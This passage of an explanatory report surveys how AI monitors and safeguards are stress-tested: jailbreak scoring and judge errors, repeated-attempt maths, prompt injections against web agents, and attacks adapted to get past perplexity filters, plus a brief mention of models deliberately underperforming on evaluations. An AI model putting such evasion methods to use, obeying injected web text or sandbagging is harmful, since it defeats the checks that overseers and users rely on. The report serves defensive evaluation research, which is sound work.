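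Some of it also comes from asking different questions. A company that wants to know how many attacks will succeed next month needs a realistic estimate of its attackers. A company deciding whether to rely on a monitor where one failure would be catastrophic needs to know whether a determined attacker can succeed at all. Carlini and colleagues accept both purposes, and say a test of a spam filter whose attackers have no direct access to the model should differ greatly from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

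### Vague goals and missing limits

Both sides assume that a tester can write down the attacker's goal and limits. Rando and colleagues argue that this has become difficult for language models, partly because "harmful" has no formal definition and partly because the assumed attackers have grown stronger. Some studies of language models let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it, whereas attackers in image research could not change the weights even if they knew them. Users cannot make such changes to a monitor that runs on a company's server.

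Schwinn and colleagues describe an attacker's capability in terms of knowledge, constraints and computational effort. They use constraints both to reflect practical limits, such as the range of valid pixel values or the need to avoid detection, and to let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. A rule that an attacker may change at most 20 tokens helps researchers compare defences but usually doesn't reflect a practical limit.

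Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper say whether it studies a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding. For security problems, they think showing that an attack works is useful even without an exact definition of "harmful", provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, measurable problems, as do Schwinn and colleagues. Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view that the problems have become messier because researchers have finally moved on from toy problems to real ones.

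A monitor test can sometimes be realistic and still produce results that are easy to compare. Rando and colleagues note that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as getting an agent to send an email, and that a tester can check directly whether it happened. In the office example, a tester could let the attacker write one page of a report and make 100 attempts, and count a success whenever the agent sends a particular file to a particular address. Those limits make results comparable and match what a third party could actually do. Success is harder to define when the attacker is the user, because somebody has to judge whether the code the agent wrote counts as malware and would be of any use.

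### Testing several levels of attacker

A tester can cover both the typical case and the worst case by testing the same monitor against attackers with different levels of access. One attacker sees only whether the monitor blocked an action, a second also sees its scores, and a third also has its weights. Readers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can look at the result for the third attacker, and a company that knows its users never see scores can give more weight to the result for the first. If robustness is high against the first attacker and close to zero against the third, the company also learns how much it depends on keeping the monitor secret.

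Testing at several levels also helps check the test itself. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a result in which a defence appears more robust to a strictly stronger attacker than to a weaker one. Suppose a monitor withstands attacks on 90 of 100 harmful goals at the first level, 70 at the second and 80 at the third. The third-level attacker, who has the weights, could ignore them and repeat the second-level attacks, so the true figure for the third level is at most 70, and the search at that level must have missed some successful attacks.

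The check works only if each attacker can do everything the previous one could, with the same goals and at least the same budget. It doesn't work across the user, the third party and the monitored model, because each writes a different part of the input or has different goals. Each needs a separate set of tests.

Results at several levels don't show how common each kind of attacker is, which an operator needs to know if a more robust monitor does worse on ordinary traffic. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A monitor's operator would need to estimate how often attackers appear, and how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do.

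### Why cost limits need a date

Which attacks fit a threat model's budget depends on prices, and these change quickly. AI agents now do work that once needed skilled people. Suppose an attack takes a specialist ten hours at $100 an hour. A tester modeling casual users as attackers might leave it out because few of them would spend $1,000. If an agent can later do the same work for $20, the test should include it.

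A tester's assumptions about the limits of attackers' skill go out of date in the same way. Even if the companies that run the most capable models block attackers' requests for help, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

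Better safeguards increase the effort an attack requires. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed depended on their skills, the tools they had and the models they tested. An evaluator who uses such a figure as the time an attacker needs should give its date and state what help the testers had from AI, so that others can repeat the measurement when the tools improve. AISI's principles likewise recommend that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, since safeguards that were robust enough at release may not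 stay that way.

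## How do evaluators check that a counted success is a working attack?

A threat model defines the attacker's goal, but a judge, which can be a person, rule or model, still has to decide whether each attempt achieved it. Suppose a tester rewrites a request for malware, the prompt filter passes it, and the main model replies with a program. Before counting this as a success, an evaluator needs to know whether the filter really missed the request, whether the program is working malware, and whether the judge labelled the result correctly.

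Evaluators can usually check the filter's decision easily by reading it from a log, though the fault in EvadeML's feature extraction shows that the log can be wrong. Checking whether the payload works is harder. If the target is an agent, evaluators can look for the intended effect, and may find that the agent followed planted instructions without finishing the task. If the target is a chatbot, it produces only text, so evaluators need a judge to decide whether that text would help the attacker.

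### Altered text that lost its meaning

Researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common, when most attacks on text changed a few words to make a classifier mislabel it, for example by labelling a positive film review negative. Such an attack works only if the altered review is still positive. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one example, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" into "baffling". The classifier then labelled the review negative, as many human readers would have.

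The paper lists four constraints that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: keeping its meaning, staying grammatical, sharing most of its characters with the original, and looking unaltered to a reader.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether each change had preserved the text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two texts were, which encourages high ratings whenever most of the words match.

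The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until its changes scored about 4, and added a grammar checker. Its success rates on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from the limits on meaning, since removing only the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, so TextFooler's published advantage had come from looser limits.

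Strict automatic limits also reject some valid changes, such as a thorough rewording that keeps the meaning. The low success rates therefore apply to cautious synonym swaps, not to everything an attacker could write.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark from altered texts. They kept an automatically altered text only if at least four out of five people agreed on its label and that label matched the original's, and they discarded about 90% of these texts. Against classifiers of film reviews, the success rate of the TextFooler attack fell from 95.38% to 8.97% after filtering, and no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task after filtering.

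The paper's abstract attributes the 90% rejection rate to changed meanings and misled annotators, but its own breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the altered texts, mostly because they changed too many words or failed to fool two other models. People then rejected 30% to 40% of the rest because they couldn't agree on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. At the midpoints of these ranges, 70 of every 100 altered texts fail the automatic filters, about 18 fail the human check and 12 survive. An attack that fools only one model is still a working attack if that model is the monitor under test, so the 90% greatly overstates how many texts had lost their payload.

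In a larger survey, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) had 378 people label film and service reviews as positive or negative. People gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's. But they also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. The results varied widely across the nine attacks. For two of them, people labelled just 55.4% of the altered reviews correctly, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler, they labelled 85.9% correctly, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews.

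TextFooler therefore did badly when people rated how well its changes preserved meaning, but well when they chose a label. The two surveys used different texts, but their results are compatible because a review can lose much of its content and still be clearly positive. Evaluators have to ask about the property the attacker needs to preserve, which the proofreader check described earlier could not do. The participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered, which matters only if a person will read the text and care that it was altered.

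Some recent monitor tests include a check of this kind. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested probes meant to detect malicious prompts and used a language model to compare a sample of altered prompts with their originals. The model labeled 94.6% of the pairs as preserving the user's intent. Intent is the right thing to check because the probes are supposed to detect it, and if the labels are correct, lost intent can explain only a small share of the probes' misses.

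### Scoring a chatbot's answers

Many early studies counted a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal, such as "I cannot help with that." Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this test greatly overstated what attackers could get. When they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

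Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with a set of scoring instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. An answer rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for conviction scores 0.5.

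To compare judges, the researchers sent forbidden requests to four models using 17 jailbreaks and collected 1,361 answers. Five people rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers treated the median rating, also converted to a scale from 0 to 1, as correct. The table covers six of the nine automated judges. A positive average error means the judge rated answers as more harmful than people did. The last column compares how judges and people ranked the jailbreaks, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

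| Judge | Average error | Size of error on answers people found harmful | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.012 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

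Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank highest the jailbreaks that people ranked lowest, so picking one at random would have been a better way to find the most dangerous jailbreak.

OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite mistake and missed most of the harm. When people found an answer at least partly harmful, the tool's score was off by 0.761 on average. Its average error across all answers looks moderate because most of them were harmless and it scored these close to zero. A monitor tested with such a strict judge would look stronger than it is.

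Evaluators also need to check the requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, ask for instructions for making a bomb, so one weakness can count 24 times. Other sets include questions that nobody could answer, or that chatbots answer without a jailbreak. An answer to the latter doesn't show that an attack worked.

### How much use is the answer?

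Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing. To separate the two effects, they tested 37 jailbreaks on requests that the model would answer without one. They sent forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model trained to answer them, and ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

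Few people can judge the answers to truly harmful requests well enough to measure this loss. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. These included 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems. They got the Llama models to refuse through either instructions or further training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safeguards and reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. They also reworded the same problems to involve unicorns and other harmless oddities, to measure how well the model could solve strangely worded problems when it had no reason to refuse.

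They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

jailbreak tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't refusing. JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the questions where the jailbreak got any answer. A tax of 0 means the attacker gets the model's full ability, and a tax of 1 means every answer is wrong.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The prompt-rewriting attack PAIR reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the maths problems by about 91%. The model normally solved 93.9% of them, so only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained were right. Two of the attacks got an answer from Claude more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

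Directly reversing the training and instructions that caused the refusals restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so they had not damaged the models. Rewriting a question could damage it, for example by dropping a number, so Nikolić and colleagues also tried telling the rewriting model to change only the question's context. They found no clear link between a jailbreak's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy. The reduction also did not shrink with larger models or consistently grow with harder problems.

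An evaluator therefore needs both numbers, and multiplying the success rate by JailUtil gives the share of all questions for which the attacker gets a correct answer. Suppose one jailbreak gets an answer to 90% of questions and 10% of those answers are right, so the attacker gets correct answers to 9% of all questions. Another jailbreak gets an answer to only 20% of questions, but 90% of those answers are right, so the attacker gets correct answers to 18%. The second jailbreak is more useful to the attacker, but a ranking by success rate would put the first one ahead.

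The tax depends partly on the type of question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. The same Llama model normally answered 79.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, so even if a jailbreak reduced it to guessing, the tax would be only about 68%. A high tax is also less reassuring if attackers can check the answers. For example, someone who asks for a program can run it and ask again if it fails.

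An attack confirmed to be active in one setting may be inactive in another. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) study detectors for models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. They conclude that evaluators must confirm an attack is active in every condition where they score a detector.

### Eight attacks and three judges

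Researchers still use judges that count anything other than a refusal as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this affects results. They ran eight jailbreak methods on 50 requests from AdvBench against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, which makes 150 combinations of request and model per method. They scored the results in three ways:

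- Keyword matching counts a success if an answer contains none of the listed refusal phrases.
- A classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
- Another language model, Qwen3-30B, follows StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, and again a score above 0.5 counts.

The table gives the success rates for three of the methods, the average over all eight, and the unchanged requests.

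| Method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight methods according to two of the judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal phrase, but they gave the attacker only the original question.

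No judge was the strictest for every type of attack. The classifier counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge for translation, but none for the fictional story, where the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. The study has no human labels for the individual answers, so it is unclear how many of those 56 were working attacks. If most were, the classifier missed an entire type of working attack.

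Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers selected answers. When a method produced several, the Qwen3 judge scored all of them and the highest score counted, while the classifier received only one answer, picked by a separate model. The Qwen3 model also wrote the prompts for the persuasion method and guided PAIR's search, so the judge was not independent of these attacks. The judge counted persuasion as successful on all 50 requests to Vicuna, while the classifier counted nine successes.

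The right definition of success also depends on the kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a dangerous activity may need to be correct and practical to be useful, while a harassing message can do harm just by existing. A judge that requires specific instructions suits requests for dangerous help but could wrongly count harassing messages as failed attacks.

### What repeated attempts add

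Nguyen and colleagues then changed how many answers two of the methods could collect from Vicuna. At first, the fictional story got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, according to the Qwen3 judge. A method that keeps rewriting the request got up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When each method was limited to five answers per request, the story succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

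The ranking had reversed, but not necessarily because of the number of answers. The new limit also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so it had fewer starting points. The two methods also used different amounts of computation for five answers, because rewriting makes extra calls to a model between answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, with no attack and the software's default amount of randomness. When the model had answered each request only once, none of the three judges had counted a success. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching counted a success on all 50 requests, the classifier on 80% and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. An informal reading of the answers put the figure at about 42%. To measure what an attack contributes, a tester should therefore compare it with the unchanged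 request, asked the same number of times.

The earlier example of an attacker with 50 attempts against a monitor is a case of a general formula. If each of K independent attempts at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. With 400 attempts it rises to about 98%, even though the attack itself hasn't improved.

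The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Neither is true when an attacker learns from failed attempts, so that attacker may do better or worse than the formula predicts. The formula can also overstate the risk when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 1%, and from that average the formula predicts success on 60% of requests after 90 attempts each. The attacker would actually succeed on about 84% of the first half and none of the second, or 42% overall.

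Repeated attempts compound a judge's mistakes in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of useless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 50 useless answers is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Although the judge seems accurate on single answers, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests if each were tried 50 times.

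### Judges and attacked outputs

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of answers, then use it on answers that look quite different because an attack produced them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges work on such answers. The researchers ran four attacks and plain repeated requests on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the outputs. They compared these labels with the decisions of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, which had done well in the StrongREJECT comparison.

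On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 58% for Gemma-27B. Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. On the Llama model's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

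Using several judges was not enough to fix this either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so their agreement does not prove that an attack worked.

The researchers corrected an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of the judge's counted successes that people also labelled harmful. If a judge counts a success on 80% of requests and its precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, an attack that samples a large number of answers had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

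The paper recommends collecting several counted successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 25% of counted successes are real and errors are independent, five counted successes have a 76% chance of including at least one real one. The researchers also selected 41 requests on which the judges were more often right, which raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. But a test limited to such requests may leave out subtler harms, such as propaganda.

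The coin-flip result applies to difficult cases. To reduce the labelling work, the researchers had people review only outputs that a version of StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong, so the judges' accuracy over all outputs would probably be higher. The labels also record whether the model went along with the request, not whether its answer was correct. A malicious program that doesn't run could still count as harmful, so the corrected success rates may overstate how much an attacker gains.

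The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the labelled outputs were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs, which makes 22% harmful, but it gives the harmful share as 78%. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the harmfulness score rises. If so, people agreed with only about 22% of the successes StrongREJECT counted. This is much worse than in the earlier comparison, but one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave StrongREJECT far more chances to make a mistake.

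### Harm that the judge misses

Multiplying by precision can only lower a success rate. It removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed, and nobody in the *Coin Flip* study labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of error. If a share α of answers are real successes, the judge reports

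TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose 30% of answers are real successes. A strict judge that recognises 40% of them and never counts a failure would report 12%. A generous judge that recognises 90% of them but also counts 20% of the failures would report 41%. Correcting for precision would leave the strict judge's figure at 12%, because its precision is already perfect, even though 12% is further from the true 30% than the generous judge's 41%.

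The judge's error rates can also differ between attacks, enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose attack A actually succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 20%. If the judge recognises 60% of A's successes and counts 5% of its failures as successes, A's measured success rate is 21.5%. If the judge recognises 90% of B's successes and counts 20% of its failures as successes, B's measured rate is 34%.

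To estimate how much a judge misses, an evaluator can have people label a random sample of the answers the judge counted as failures. If they find nothing harmful in 300 of these answers, the share of harmful ones is below 1% with about 95% confidence. If an attack collects 10,000 answers to a single request, the judge could still have missed nearly 100 harmful ones, and one may be enough for the attacker.

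## When does a test make a monitor look weaker than it is?

An attack counted as a success may have a working payload and a correct label but be impossible for a real attacker to repeat. This happens when the tester uses something attackers don't have, such as gradients or scores from a hidden system, unlimited attempts that nobody notices, or control over text that somebody else writes. The tester may also have run the monitor without its usual accompanying safeguards. Each of these conditions can lower measured robustness, though each is sometimes worth assuming as a worst case.

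### Gradients, scores and unnoticed attempts

Suppose a tester gets 80 of 100 harmful requests past a prompt filter by using the filter's weights, but only 15 by trial and error. If outsiders can see only whether the filter blocked a request, the first result poorly predicts how many requests they will get through.

Assuming that the attacker has full access is still sensible if the weights are public or might leak. Attacks can also transfer between models. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) prepared attacks on Llama2-7b, whose weights are public, and sent them to larger models, including GPT-4o. Success rates stayed high against most of these models. An attacker can therefore use one model's gradients to help attack another model whose gradients are unavailable.

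Testers also work on their own copy of a system, where they can make as many attempts as they like. One attack in the same study could take up to 100,000 steps per request.

Far fewer attempts can be enough if the attacker gets detailed feedback. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections collected from real web pages on seven web agents, using 1,024 tasks. In their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, they reset the agent's environment and had one model diagnose the problem and another rewrite the injection. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

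Somebody who posts an injection on a public page can't rewind a stranger's visit or see why the agent ignored the text. But if they can practise on the product, 64 visits would hardly be noticed. The higher figures are therefore reasonable for a patient attacker with a particular target, but they would overstate the danger from people who copy the same injection onto many pages and never check the results.

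### Text that the attacker could not write

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests of web agents for giving attackers too much control over web pages. An attacker who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. Other tests laid coloured text over a page without explaining how an outsider could put it there. In WASP, the attacker can only do what an ordinary user of the site can, such as posting a comment, but the main results still assume that the attacker knows what the agent's user has asked for.

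*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the channel matters. It tested attacks on eight agents across nine simulated websites. Some attacks placed text on a web page, as an ordinary passage, a pop-up, a warning notice or an advertisement. Others added text to the user's own instruction, which a third party normally can't do. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

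| Agent's model | Average across websites | Text added to the user's instruction | Most successful type of web page attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 56.6% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.2% | 22.5% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.2% | 39.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.7% | 32.5% | 0.5% |

(For text added to Sonnet 5.5's instructions, the paper's table gives 39.8% but its text gives 32.9%.)

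Sonnet 5.5 is only slightly more robust than Sonnet 4.5 on average, but it is far more robust against a third party who can write only on web pages. If a tester attacks a monitor through both the user's messages and web pages and reports one average, that average can similarly understate the monitor's robustness against such a third party.

Adding text to the user's instruction is still worth testing, because an attacker may persuade a user to paste in a prompt from elsewhere. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise accepts that letting attackers change anything in an agent's environment helps validate defences, but it limits its own attackers to places they could realistically reach. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also put injections only in places that malicious strangers could reasonably reach, but it required each place to have room for an injection of any length. This favours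 the attacker because it rules out short fields such as usernames.

Tests can also give attackers information that real attackers would have to find out for themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause.

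Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the participants may have missed better attacks. The results also leave out some harmful actions, because in most scenarios an attack counted as failed if the agent's final reply revealed it.

### Testing a monitor without the rest of the system

A monitor's miss leads to harm only if everything after it fails too. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 100 injections, and the agent behind it would follow 10 of the same 100. An injection succeeds only if the monitor misses it and the agent follows it, so anywhere from 0 to 10 could succeed. If the two failures were independent, about 2 would succeed, but an injection that fools one model may be more likely to fool the other.

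Chen and colleagues measured this overlap by using each of fifteen models both as an agent, which carried out a task on a page with an injection, and as a detector, which only had to classify whether the page contained one. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection as an agent, it also flagged the page when used as a detector. A test of the agents alone would therefore greatly overstate how many of these injections would get through a system that also had the detector. But the most accurate of the general-purpose models also wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

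Testing one component by itself helps identify which one needs work and prepare for cases where another component fails or is switched off. But the 74% comes from injections that nobody had adapted to the detector. An attacker who faces both the agent and the detector will look for text that gets past both.

### How Boreiko and colleagues measured unnatural text

Boreiko and colleagues studied what happens when attackers adapt to an added filter that blocks unnatural text. Many of the strongest automated attacks on chat models produce gibberish, which can make them seem impractical. Other attacks are designed to produce readable text. Published success rates for the two kinds were hard to compare because each attack had its own limits on wording and computation.

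The filter measures a prompt's perplexity, or how unlikely its text is. Boreiko and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in Dolma, a public collection of text. The probability that token w_n follows token w_{n−1} is

P(w_n | w_{n−1}) = C(w_{n−1}, w_n) / C(w_{n−1}),

where C is the number of times a token or pair occurs. If "peanut" occurs 1,000 times and "peanut butter" 400 times, the probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.4. The researchers added one to every pair's count so that pairs missing from the collection would not have zero probability.

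They then calculated perplexity over windows of eight tokens, each of which contains seven pairs:

perplexity = (1/P_1 × 1/P_2 × … × 1/P_7)^(1/7).

A window's perplexity would be 100 if every token in it had a 1 in 100 chance of following the previous one. A prompt passes the filter if the perplexity is below 38,276 in every window. The researchers chose this very permissive threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

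Earlier filters calculated perplexity with a language model, often the same one the attacker was targeting. The result then depends on the target, so it can't serve as a common limit for attacks on different models. Adversarial inputs can also fool a neural network, and running the network takes more computation than looking up the count for a pair of tokens. With counts, anyone can see which pair made a prompt look unnatural. The counts come from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and online discussions, to cover many kinds of ordinary text. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because many of them are too rare to count reliably even in natural text.

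The filter works much worse in some other languages. It rejected 0.3% of the study's harmful requests in English, but 29% of them in German and 69% in Finnish. A company with German- or Finnish-speaking users could hardly use it as it is.

To compare costs, the researchers estimated the floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that each attack needed. Processing k tokens with a model that has d parameters takes about

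2 × k × d

operations, so 1,000 tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters take about 14 trillion. Calculating gradients requires a further pass through the model, which they counted as twice as expensive. Their totals include any other models that an attack uses, such as one that rewrites prompts or judges answers. But they leave out the work of preparing ready-made prompts in advance, which makes two of the attacks look cheaper than they were.

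### What happened when the attacks adapted

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters and were all instructed to answer safely. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, search for effective strings by replacing tokens and don't try to keep the text readable. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST are designed to produce more natural text.

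The researchers first ran each attack without the filter and checked which of the resulting prompts the filter would have let through. They then changed each attack to search only for prompts that would pass. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Same prompts, filter added | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
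| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For GCG with the filter added, the paper prints an average of 9%, but its figures for the individual models run from 0% to 3% and average about 1%.)

If a system has this filter, a tester who ignores the filter would overstate PRS's success rate by 7 percentage points. A tester who runs the original attack and discards every prompt that fails the filter would understate the rate by 82 points. Discarding those unnatural prompts is correct, since none of them would work, but the tester then needs to search again for prompts that pass the filter.

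The adapted attacks also did better than those designed to read naturally. PRS had the highest success rate on all ten models. GCG did better than the three more natural attacks on average, though not on every model.

The prompts that succeeded under the limit still read unnaturally. Against Llama2-7b, the median perplexity of PRS's text fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold, but the example in the paper is a jumble of words. A person reading the prompts would notice at once. When the researchers tightened the threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to succeed on more than 25% of requests against Llama2-7b. A filter that strict would also reject many more ordinary prompts.

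The study doesn't show that natural wording is weak in general, because PAIR and AutoDAN relied on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open-weight model, to write their text, and skilled people might write better prompts. GCG also needs gradients and PRS needs the probabilities of particular tokens, which a chatbot's users don't normally see. Boreiko and colleagues gave every attacker full access to estimate how the models would do in a bad case.

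Counting computation mattered in the comparison of filter types. On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both the filter based on counts and one based on the model's own perplexity, but the perplexity filter took about 4.5 times as much computation to beat. A tester with a small enough computing budget would have concluded that the perplexity filter was safer.

### Agents that start to follow an attacker

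Tests of agents can also make a system look weak by counting an attack as successful too early. WASP measures partial and full success separately. An attack partly succeeds if the agent turns away from the user's task to follow the injected instruction. WASP uses a language model to detect this from a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attack fully succeeds if the attacker's goal has been achieved at the end of the run, which WASP checks with fixed rules.

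Evtimov and colleagues built the test on working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and a forum like Reddit. They wrote 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. They combined each goal with two ordinary user tasks and two styles of injection, making 84 cases. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent's model | Began to follow the attacker | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
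|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading pages as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web page text low priority | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across all the set-ups tested, agents began to follow the attacker in 17% to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. In one set of GPT-4o runs that the researchers checked by hand, the agent took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, and often it got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker.

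If the harm comes only from the finished action, counting every diverted agent makes o1 look about five times as vulnerable as it was. But the first stage still matters because, as Huang and colleagues point out, an agent that follows a link may land on a page the attacker controls, where it will meet more malicious text. For a monitor whose job is to spot injections, the first step may be the right place to test. *AgentWatcher* (2026) used WASP this way, measuring only what the agent did when it first saw the injected instruction. The resulting success rate doesn't measure how many projects the attacker would have deleted.

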